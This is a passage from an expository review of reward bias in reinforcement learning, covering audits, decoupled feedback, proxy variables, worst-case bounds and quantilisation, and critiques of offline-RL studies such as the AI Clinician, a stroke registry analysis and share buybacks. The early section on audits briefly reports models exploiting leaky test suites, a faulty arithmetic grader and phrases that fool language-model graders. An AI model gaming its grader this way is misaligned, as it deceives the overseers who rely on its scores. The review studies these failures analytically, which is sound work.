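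### Better measurements of some cases

An audit measures a random sample of cases a second time with a more reliable method. The average difference between the two measurements estimates the bias, which the company can then subtract:

corrected average = average of R over all cases + average of (y − R) over the audited cases

In the earlier example of two chat scripts, script A's rating of 60% is accurate, but script B's true rate of 40% appears as 70%. If the company interviews 100 random customers of each script, it might find that 30 of script B's customers gave a good rating although they were dissatisfied. Script B's corrected rate would then be 0.70 − 0.30 = 0.40, with a standard error of about 0.05. This estimate is precise enough to show that script A is better, and the company does not need to know why the ratings were wrong.

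Ratings this poor add little precision beyond what the interviews provide. If only 5% of ratings were wrong, combining the two sources would require about a fifth as many interviews to reach the same precision as interviews alone.

Audits remove errors in the outcome but not confounding, so they complement randomisation. In the hospital example where treatment was harmful but staff over-recorded recovery, the trial wrongly showed a benefit of 0.10. Auditing the trial's outcomes would lower the treated group's recorded recovery rate from 0.65 to 0.50. The untreated group's rate is 0.55, so the trial would then give the true effect of −0.05.

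The standard used in an audit can also be wrong. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) used a stricter set of tests to examine programming tests that let some wrong programs pass. According to Gupta and Joshi, only about half of the programs that passed the original tests and failed the stricter ones were actually wrong. The errors were concentrated in a few tasks. Repairing the tests for 18 of 250 tasks would remove about half of the false positives, although some of those repairs are to the stricter tests. Audits can therefore save effort by looking first for the few cases that cause many of the errors.

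An audit also goes out of date when the policy changes. In the arithmetic experiments, few of the model's outputs were graded wrongly at first, but soon almost all were. Egashira and colleagues tried replacing the faulty grader with a perfect one at regular intervals. Gupta and Joshi report that doing so every tenth step was enough to keep learning from plateauing, though it was still delayed. Preventing collapse required a perfect grader every second step, and even then the model kept producing the trigger word.

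Auditors can use the errors they find to improve the grader. In another study in the survey, researchers retrained a language-model grader on phrases that had fooled it. Retraining prevented all eight collapses that had occurred with the original grader. But a new search then found phrases that fooled the retrained graders 9% to 31% of the time.

### Checking a reward from somewhere else

Everitt and colleagues describe a household robot whose reward sensor short-circuits in the shower and reports the maximum reward. If the robot can ask someone in the kitchen how useful standing in the shower is, it gets an answer that the water can't affect. They call this decoupled feedback.

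Suppose there are two states, each with a true reward of 0 or 1, and at most one of them distorts what the agent observes while it is there. An ordinary agent sees 0 in state 1 and 1 in state 2. The true rewards could be 0 and 1, but also 0 and 0, or 1 and 1. If the agent can instead observe both rewards from each state, and sees 0 and 1 each time, it can be certain that these are the true rewards, because any other pair would require both states to distort the observations.

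In the general result, if at most q states distort rewards, the agent can learn every true reward provided it can observe each one either from a state known to be reliable or from more than 2q different states. With q = 2, for example, five states are enough, because at least three of them give the true reward, which is a majority. Careful evaluations by a supervisor in a laboratory can meet this condition. Watching an expert may not, since the agent learns only about states the expert can reach from the state they are both in.

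The agent still has to visit the viewpoints. The proof has it wander at random, which could take up to about 49 million steps on average with ten states, four actions and journeys of up to three steps. A better search would be much faster.

Decoupled feedback fails when the error is in the thing being observed, because observing it from somewhere else doesn't remove the error. If riders press customers for five stars, the rating is the same wherever the company reads it. The company would have to ask the customers again without the riders present.

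### Two indirect signs of a hidden factor

Proximal causal learning corrects for confounding with two indirect measurements of the hidden factor, called proxies.

In the first hospital example, treatment raised recovery by 0.10 but appeared to lower it by 0.20, because the database did not record severity. Suppose the database does record two related facts. A nurse flags some patients as worrying on arrival, 70% of severe cases and 20% of mild ones. Some patients come by ambulance, 60% of severe cases and 10% of mild ones. The records then show:

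| Patients | Share flagged | Recovery rate |
|---|---|---|
| Treated, came by ambulance | 0.68 | 0.42 |
| Treated, came another way | 0.52 | 0.58 |
| Untreated, came by ambulance | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Untreated, came another way | 0.25 | 0.75 |

Comparing patients with the same nurse's flag, as if the flag were severity, still gives a biased effect estimate of about −0.15, because the flag is often wrong.

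The two proxies together do correct the bias. Among treated patients, those who came by ambulance are flagged more often, by 0.16, and their recovery rate is 0.16 lower. The recovery rate with treatment is therefore 1.10 − (share flagged). The same comparison among untreated patients gives 1.00 − (share flagged). The nurse flags 45% of all patients in the hospital, so the recovery rate would be 1.10 − 0.45 = 0.65 if everyone received treatment and 1.00 − 0.45 = 0.55 if nobody did, the same rates as in the randomised trial.

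In general, with W for the flag and Z for the way of arrival, the analyst looks for a function h, called a bridge function, that satisfies

E[ R | a, z ] = E[ h(W,a) | a, z ] for every z

and then averages h(W,a) over all patients to get E[ R | do(a) ]. Shao points out that instruments lead to equations of the same type, so the same algorithms can solve both.

The method requires that, for patients of equal severity, the flag not depend on the treatment or on how the patient arrived. Arriving by ambulance must not affect recovery except through the treatment. If the nurse flagged an extra 10% of all ambulance patients just because they came by ambulance, the estimated effect would fall from 0.10 to 0.02. The proxies must also vary enough to capture the hidden factor, and two yes/no proxies are generally not enough if severity has three levels. Like weak instruments, proxies that are only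 loosely related to severity magnify every other error.

Liao and colleagues (2026) extend the method to decisions over several steps and combine datasets from different places, so that one dataset can supply what another lacks. However, proxies for severity do not help with response error.

### Worst-case bounds

Without proxies, an analyst can still work out how far confounding could have distorted the records. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 and action a has a share P(a) of the records. For those cases the average reward is known. For the rest, nobody observed what action a would have done, so the average could be anything from 0 to 1. The average reward if everyone received action a therefore lies between

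P(a) E[ R | a ] and P(a) E[ R | a ] + 1 − P(a)

The table applies this to the hospital and to Bareinboim and colleagues' clinic, where the better treatment went only to the oldest patients.

| | Lowest possible | True value | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital, treat everyone | 0.25 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| Hospital, treat nobody | 0.35 | 0.55 | 0.85 |
| Clinic, treatment 0 for everyone | 0.00 | 0.40 | 0.80 |
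| Clinic, treatment 1 for everyone | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.50 |

All the bounds are correct, but they are wide, and more data of the same kind would not narrow them. A cautious analyst who picks the option with the highest lower bound makes the wrong choice in both places. In the hospital, the highest lower bound is 0.35, but the doctors' current practice already achieves 0.60, so the bounds alone give no reason to change that practice.

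Over several steps, the same reasoning gives a pessimistic value estimate L:

L(s,a) = P(a|s) { E[ R | s,a ] + γ E[ max over a′ of L(s′,a′) | s,a ] } + (1 − P(a|s)) { r_min + γ min over s′ of max over a′ of L(s′,a′) }

For the share of cases where the recorded decision-maker took a different action, the formula assumes the lowest possible reward and the worst possible next state. The resulting lower bound can be extremely pessimistic. Suppose every step truly gives a reward of 1, γ is 0.99, and each action makes up half the records. If there is also a dead-end state with value 0, the true value is 100, but the lower bound is about 1. Knowing which next states an action could lead to would make the bound much tighter.

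Li, Zhang and Bareinboim apply worst-case reasoning to a deep Q-network in *Confounding Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Their algorithm looks for a policy that is safe in the worst environment compatible with the records. In tests on twelve Atari games with confounded records, it consistently beat the standard deep Q-network in the games where hidden confounders were present and the recorded player had seen different information from the learner. This suggests that worst-case methods are not always too cautious to be useful, at least in games. The experiments cover only confounding. Allowing for response errors of up to b_max as well would require lowering every bound by a further b_max/(1 − γ).

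### Optimising less hard

Quantilisation requires less knowledge about the errors. It is enough to know that they are rare and that good options are common. A quantilising agent chooses at random among all the options whose measured reward is above some threshold δ, rather than taking the one with the highest, so a few over-reported options are unlikely to determine the result.

Everitt and colleagues derive a guarantee for an agent that can stay in any state it likes. Let x be the largest share of states with a wrong measurement, and suppose that at least a share 1 − δ of all states have measured rewards of δ or more. The agent then picks a wrongly measured state with a probability of at most x/(1 − δ), and otherwise earns at least δ. The best threshold is δ = 1 − √x, and the average loss per step compared with the best possible reward is at most

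1 − (1 − √x)²

This is 0.06 if 0.1% of the states are wrong, 0.19 if 1% are, and 0.53 if 10% are. In all three cases, an agent that maximises the measured reward can lose almost 1 per step.

Few real tasks let the agent collect a high reward by staying in one place, so it usually has to choose between whole policies. Many of these may get their reward from the same state, where the observed reward is wrong. Everitt and colleagues describe a version that samples policies with different sources of reward, but it needs so much data and computation that they call it unsuitable for practical use.

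Quantilisation also fails when the errors are not rare. On the delivery platform with θ⋆ = 0.25 and β = 0.3, the measured reward is highest at A = 0.625S, where the true reward is negative. If the platform instead picks at random among the policies whose measured reward is within 10% of the maximum, the coefficient on S is between 0.43 and 0.82, and the average true reward is slightly lower than at A = 0.625S.

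### Comparing estimates under two policies

The delivery model allows one more check, constructed here as an illustration. The platform estimates the effectiveness of incentives, θ⋆, from data collected under a policy A = θS. If its model of the measured reward is right, the estimate should not depend on the policy. With inflated ratings, the estimate is θ⋆ + βθ, which changes with the policy's θ.

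Suppose the platform uses θ = 0.2 in some randomly chosen cities and θ = 0.4 in the others, and gets estimates of 0.31 and 0.37. The difference reveals the bias:

β = (0.37 − 0.31) / (0.4 − 0.2) = 0.3

θ⋆ = 0.31 − 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.25

The platform can now choose the best policy, A = 0.25S, without observing a true reward. A third group of cities with θ = 0.3 would test the assumed form of the error, since the estimate there should be 0.34 if that form is right. The estimates have to be precise, because a standard error of 0.01 in each would give β a standard error of 0.07.

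This check cannot detect some errors. If ratings were too high by a fixed multiple of SA, both groups of cities would give the same wrong estimate. Other errors produce a different pattern. An error of 0.3S², for example, would give estimates of 1.75 and 1.00, which fall as incentives rise.

The correction also depends on the assumed harm from side effects, A²/2. If the ratings were accurate and the true harm were only 0.2A², the data would again be the same, so the drift shows only that something in the model is wrong. To find out what, the platform has to measure the side effects directly, for example by counting riders' accidents.

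## What has reward bias done to policies learned from medical and business records?

Several researchers have trained agents on hospital or company records and reported policies that appear to beat the doctors or managers who made the original decisions. They estimated these gains from the records, without testing the policies, so any bias in the recorded rewards can also distort the estimated gain. In one study below, on drug treatment after a stroke, the gain disappeared when the researcher changed the reward formula.

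### Scoring a policy with the reward that trained it

As Rawat points out, an analyst working from a fixed log cannot control the assignments in it. The remaining option is off-policy evaluation, which estimates the value of one policy from data that another policy generated.

The two common methods are importance sampling and fitted Q-evaluation (FQE). Importance sampling uses the weights described earlier, so that patients count more if their treatment matched the new policy. FQE estimates the new policy's Q-values by repeated regression, predicting the recorded reward plus the discounted value of the action the new policy would take next. Both methods use the measured reward R, so even with unlimited data and no confounding, they converge to the policy's average of r + b, the quantity the agent maximised in training. Testing on patients left out of training guards against overfitting,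 but those patients' rewards have the same bias.

In the hospital example, doctors treat 80% of severe cases and 20% of mild ones. The table shows the recovery rates an analyst would estimate for three policies, and the true rates in the two versions of the example.

| Policy | Estimate if severity is missing | Estimate if severity is recorded | True rate, useful treatment | True rate, harmful treatment with over-recorded recoveries |
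|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treat everyone | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.50 |
| Treat nobody | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Doctors' practice | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.525 |

Without data on severity, the agent learns to treat nobody, and off-policy evaluation estimates a gain of 0.10 over the doctors. If the treatment is useful, the policy would instead lower the recovery rate by 0.05. The confounding that makes the treatment look bad also makes the learned policy look good, because the agent chose the policy that benefits most from the error.

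Recording severity solves this problem. But if the hospital over-records recovery after treatment, the evaluation ranks the three policies in the reverse of their true order.

### What pessimism protects against

Agents trained on fixed records can also favor actions that the records rarely show, a well-known problem that researchers have studied much more than reward bias. *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2018) describes agents trained on records of patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The agents tended to recommend minimal treatment for the sickest patients. Nearly all such patients had received aggressive treatment and many had died, so the agents learned to favor a treatment that doctors had rarely tried.

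Pessimistic algorithms are designed to prevent this mistake. Conservative Q-learning (CQL), for example, lowers the estimated values of actions that are rare in the records for a given state, but common actions can also have inflated rewards.

In the example of the two chat scripts, script B has an inflated rating of 70% and script A has an accurate rating of 60%. Suppose the company has used A 100 times and B 10,000 times, and a pessimistic learner subtracts 1/√N from each average, where N is the number of uses. This lowers A's score by 10 percentage points to 50% and B's by 1 point to 69%, so B's lead grows from 10 points to 19. A company that has long favoured B because of its ratings will have this kind of data.

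### The AI Clinician

The best-known medical example is the AI Clinician, which Komorowski, Celi and colleagues presented in 2018 in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*. It recommends doses of intravenous fluids and of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. The researchers trained it on 17,083 intensive-care admissions in Boston. They grouped patients' measurements into 750 states and the doses into 25 actions, with one decision every four hours. The only reward came at the end, +100 if the patient survived and −100 if not.

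They then used a form of importance sampling to evaluate the policy on 79,073 admissions to 128 other hospitals. The median estimated value was 84.5 for the AI policy and 56.9 for the clinicians' policy.

The size of this gain is a reason for doubt. Gottesman and colleagues give a rough formula for converting such values into death rates:

V ≈ γᵀ × 100 (1 − 2m)

where m is the death rate and T the average number of steps. The AI Clinician used γ = 0.99, and the stays in the Boston data lasted about 14 steps. If the other hospitals' stays were similar, the clinicians' 56.9 corresponds to a death rate of about 17%, close to the actual 16.4%. The AI policy's 84.5 corresponds to less than 2%. It is hard to believe that better doses of fluids and vasopressors could prevent nine in ten deaths.

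Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019), in *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, also noticed that a policy of giving no drugs scored higher than the clinicians in most of the 500 versions of the model that the original researchers had built. Jeter and colleagues argued that importance sampling gives almost no weight to difficult cases in which the AI policy departs from what the doctors did, while the doctors' score includes every death.

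In their reply, *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2019), Komorowski and colleagues explained that evaluating the no-drug policy uses only patients who received no drugs, and these are the healthiest. But if the 750 states captured severity, the weights would correct for this, given enough data, by counting the few untreated severe patients more heavily. So if the explanation is right, either there were too few such patients or doctors gave drugs to the sicker patients within each state, which would be confounding.

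Komorowski and colleagues also pointed out that the AI policy gives more vasopressors than the clinicians did, so it had not simply learned to withhold drugs. This is a fair answer to part of the criticism, but it does not show that the AI policy's score is free of the same error.

Two of their other checks don't rule out confounding. First, when they simulated patients under the clinicians' policy, 22.47% died, compared with 22.5% in the data. A model of Bareinboim and colleagues' clinic would also reproduce the overall recovery rate perfectly while ranking the two treatments in the wrong order. Second, in 513 of the 750 states, more than 5% of patients had received the recommended action. This only limits extrapolation, as pessimism does.

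The two sides also disagreed about the reward. Jeter and colleagues wanted it to include short-term goals such as normal blood pressure. In their own version of the system, the agent recommended no treatment for a patient whose blood pressure stayed low for hours. That version used different data and a different model, so a single patient's case is weak evidence about the original. Komorowski and colleagues replied that there is plenty of evidence that improving short-term measures can worsen long-term survival.

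I think the original researchers were right to reward survival, which is much harder to misreport than blood pressure. Vasopressors raise blood pressure whether or not they help the patient survive, so rewarding blood pressure would invite response error.

A reward that comes only at the end makes a policy harder to evaluate. In Gottesman and colleagues' data, a patient could have up to 20 treatment decisions before the outcome. If the learned policy always picks the same action in a given state, basic importance sampling can use only patients whose treatment matched it at every step. Gottesman and colleagues also found that the policy depended heavily on how they grouped patients into states. When they repeated the grouping with a different random start, the resulting policy agreed with the first on only 26% of treatment choices.

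A simulator lets researchers check an off-policy evaluation by running the policy. *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2021) describes a simplified sepsis simulator built by Oberst and Sontag. Off-policy evaluation rated a learned policy highly, but the policy did poorly when they ran it in the simulator.

In 2019 Komorowski and colleagues wrote that the AI Clinician was nowhere near ready for clinical use. A later experiment, *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, used 24 patient scenarios to study how the AI Clinician's suggestions affect prescribing, not whether they improve patient outcomes.

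### A gain that disappeared

*Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (Rhee, 2026) tests how reliable such estimates are. The data come from a registry of 129,033 stroke patients at 20 South Korean hospitals. The main analysis covers 44,894 of them, admitted after new national guidelines in 2018. The agent chooses among six options for clot-preventing drugs and cholesterol-lowering statins, first soon after the stroke and again at discharge. The outcome is the patient's score three months later on the modified Rankin Scale, which runs from 0 (no symptoms) to 6 (death).

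Rhee tested five families of algorithms and 14 reward designs, but not every combination. The first comparison used the same reward for all five families, and none showed a gain over the physicians. The later tests of reward designs used only CQL.

Rhee evaluated the policies with fitted Q evaluation (FQE). Importance sampling was unusable because a few patients received very large weights, so the 44,894 patients provided only as much information as about 94 equally weighted ones. Scoring policies by the agent's own Q-values gave results 5 to 131 times as large as FQE did.

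The standard reward had a small early component based on changes in symptoms, which were missing for about 80% of patients. The final reward was

−score/6 − 0.3 if the patient died + 0.1 if the score was 0 or 1

With this reward, the learned policy appeared to outperform the physicians by 0.0069 (p = 0.048). Adding a penalty for early neurological deterioration, a marked worsening within 72 hours, raised the gain to 0.0101 (p = 0.0002). One point on the Rankin Scale equals 1/6, or 0.167, in these units, so even the larger gain is about 6% of a point.

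Rhee then trained a model to predict each patient's score from 743 baseline features, leaving out the treatments. It explained 70% of the variation. The adjusted final reward was

−(score − predicted score)/6

Rhee adjusted the deterioration penalty in the same way, by subtracting its predicted value. With both adjustments, the gain fell to 0.0025 (p = 0.291).

To find out which adjustment mattered, Rhee used a factorial design, which combines both versions of one component with both versions of the other:

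| | Original deterioration penalty | Adjusted deterioration penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Original final reward | +0.0101 | about +0.006 |
| Adjusted final reward | −0.0065 | +0.0025 |

Adjusting the final reward lowered the gain by 0.0101 on average (p = 0.001). With the original penalty, it lowered the gain by 0.0167. Adjusting the penalty as well then raised the gain by 0.0090, for a net change of −0.0076. Rhee attributes 218.6% of this net change to the final reward. The share exceeds 100% because the two changes partly cancelled.

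The pattern was similar for one-year outcomes, which were available for 35,744 patients. The gain was 0.0133 (p = 0.001) with the raw outcome and −0.0004 (p = 0.843) after subtracting the predicted outcome.

Rhee calls the cause reward-embedded confounding. Sicker patients receive more intensive treatment and have worse outcomes. The reward therefore reflects severity, which the agent incorrectly learns as an effect of the treatment.

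### Why the E-value missed the problem

A standard check for confounding had given no warning. The E-value is the strength, expressed as a risk ratio, that an unrecorded confounder's links with both the treatment and the outcome would need in order to explain an estimate away. For an observed risk ratio RR, it is

E = RR + √( RR (RR − 1) )

The gain of 0.0101 had an E-value of 18.37, which would normally mean that only an implausibly strong confounder could explain it. Rhee argues that this does not hold here because the E-value covers only unrecorded factors, while baseline severity was recorded and entered through the reward.

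The E-value is also hard to interpret. The gain is a difference between average rewards, so there is no risk ratio to put into the formula. Rhee instead uses exp(gain/standard error), which is about 9.4 here, and acknowledges that this is non-standard. With this method, a more precise estimate gets a higher E-value even if the estimated gain is the same. Rhee had 15 cross-validation results from three random seeds and conservatively counted them as three independent results. Counting all 15 as independent would raise the E-value from 18 to 302, although nothing about the possible confounders would have changed.

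### Was it confounding?

Rhee's explanation has a problem. Suppose a patient's predicted score is 4, and one drug would lead to a 3 and another to a 5. Leaving aside the extra terms for death and good outcomes, the rewards are −0.50 and −0.83 before the adjustment and +0.17 and −0.17 after it. The first drug's reward is higher by 0.33 in both cases.

The same is true of whole policies. If f(x₀) is the score predicted from the baseline x₀, subtracting it changes the value of every policy π by the same amount:

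V′_π = V_π + (γ/6) E[ f(x₀) ]

This is one of the harmless reward changes described earlier. Under exact evaluation, the gap between two fixed policies would stay the same however strongly severity affects the outcome, so something else must explain the change.

One possibility is that the objective changed. The adjusted reward drops the extra terms for death and for good outcomes, which depend on what happens after treatment. If a patient who would have died instead survives with a score of 5, the standard reward rises by 0.47 and the adjusted reward by 0.17. A policy that saved lives would therefore lose part of its measured advantage.

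A separate analysis in the paper estimates that treatment with two antiplatelet drugs lowers the death rate by 0.5 percentage points. If the learned policy achieved the same reduction, dropping the death term would account for 0.0015 of the fall in gain from 0.0101 to 0.0025, or about a fifth.

The changed objective can't be the whole explanation, because two of Rhee's comparisons involve only functions of the baseline. In the one-year analysis, neither version of the final reward has extra terms for death or good outcomes. In the lower row of the factorial table, the only difference is the predicted risk of deterioration, which should have no effect, yet the gain moves from −0.0065 to +0.0025. That change of 0.0090 is nearly as large as the gain the study was meant to explain.

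That leaves several explanations, which may all be partly true:

- Rhee trained a new policy for each reward, so the comparisons are not between fixed policies. Exact learning would find the same best policy either way, but a neural network may not.
- The evaluation may separate severity from treatment imperfectly, much as the ordinary regressions in the retail pricing study failed to separate product features from price.
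- The agent's state contains 421 features, while the model that predicts outcomes uses 743. If some of the omitted features influenced the physicians' choices, the original evaluation was confounded, and the adjustment removed part of the confounding.

Another of Rhee's checks supports the second explanation. It estimates the effect of statins without reinforcement learning, by fitting one outcome model to the 40,571 patients who received them and another to the 4,403 who did not. Subtracting the predicted score reduced the estimated benefit by 75%, from 0.0355 to 0.0088. Here the objective stayed the same, and the models used 719 of the 743 features. With exact models the estimate would not have changed, so most of the reduction probably came from imperfect fit, particularly in the smaller group.

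These figures need some caution because the paper's two values for the overall raw effect are hard to reconcile. The raw estimate of 0.0355 equals 0.21 points on the Rankin Scale, but the breakdown by age and sex puts the effect at 0.006 points.

A cleaner test would evaluate one fixed learned policy with and without the predicted score, keeping the terms for death and good outcomes. Any change in the gap between the policy and the physicians would then reflect a fault in the evaluation. Dropping the two terms in a separate step would show how much the objective matters.

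Rhee's practical conclusion still holds, because a gain that depends on a supposedly harmless adjustment is not evidence of better treatment. Direct analysis also found no significant reduction in repeat ischaemic strokes for any of the treatments compared. But the study does not show that confounding through the reward produced the original gain. The errors of the whole procedure may be about as large as the effect it was meant to measure.

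### Share buybacks

Li and colleagues apply IV-Q-learning to 5,666 share buybacks by 1,195 US firms between 1996 and 2020. The action is the amount spent as a fraction of the firm's market value, and the state is the firm's earnings per share.

The true reward is the value that the firm creates in each period, including things that don't appear in its accounts, such as research and reputation. The measured reward is the abnormal return on its shares over the five days around an earnings announcement, which is the return beyond what the market's movement would imply. Investors' mood can distort this return, and firms tend to buy back more shares when they think pessimism has made them too cheap.

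The instrument relies on investors' attention to analysts' forecasts. Suppose analysts expect earnings of $3.00 per share, and a firm with 100 million shares has earned $299 million, or $2.99 per share. If we ignore the interest lost on the cash, the firm can reach $3.00 by buying back a third of a percent of its shares. Firms that would otherwise narrowly miss the forecast are more likely to buy back shares. Li and colleagues argue that a narrow miss is mostly bad luck, so it shifts buybacks for reasons unrelated to the error in the reward.

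| | Actual buybacks | Learned optimum |
|---|---|---|
| Mean, share of firm value | 1.5% | 3.4% |
| Median, share of firm value | 0.9% | 3.3% |

The learned policy recommends roughly the same amount at every level of earnings, and the results hardly change for discount factors between 0.85 and 0.99.

Li and colleagues call the gap between actual and learned buybacks reinforcement bias, but the gap doesn't measure that bias directly. Their general definition of reinforcement bias covers only the error that feedback adds. Measuring it would require comparing a learner that updates its policy from biased returns with one whose estimates don't affect the data. Their table compares an algorithm's recommendation with the decisions of managers who were not running that algorithm. The managers may have bought back less because they had little cash or better uses for it, or because they cared about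 more than five days of returns.

A comparison with ordinary Q-learning on the same records would be useful because it would show how much the instrument changes the recommendation. It would not measure reinforcement bias, because the records are fixed and there is no feedback.

One of their regressions also fits poorly with this interpretation. Firms that have made more buybacks are closer to the optimum, whereas one might expect them to be further from it if feedback made the error grow. Older firms, however, are further away. These regressions explain only 1–2% of the variation in the size of the gap, so they are weak evidence either way.

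The learned optimum is uncertain. The first-stage F statistic, which measures how strongly the instruments predict buybacks, is 12.19, just above the rule-of-thumb minimum of 10. It comes from a simpler one-period regression with one endogenous variable, while the full model has three: the buyback, its square, and its product with earnings per share.

The squared term matters most because the optimum depends on how quickly the benefits of larger buybacks diminish. At any given level of earnings, a binary instrument can show how the average reward changes when average buybacks rise, but not whether a further increase would add less reward. The algorithm has to infer this by comparing firms with different earnings and assuming that the reward function is quadratic.

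The instrument may also affect the reward directly, since returns around an earnings announcement respond to the earnings news. A stronger instrument would not solve this problem. In the stroke study, Rhee tried each hospital's rate of prescribing anticoagulants as an instrument. It was strong, with an F statistic of 516, but it was related to so many other differences between patients that Rhee considered it invalid.

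Finally, the buyback itself may inflate the five-day return. It raises earnings per share by reducing the number of shares, and investors may reward the firm for meeting its forecast even if the business is no more valuable than before. That would be response error, like the riders' inflated ratings. Because the instrument leads firms to buy back more shares, it would also increase this error, and the learned optimum of 3.4% could be too high.
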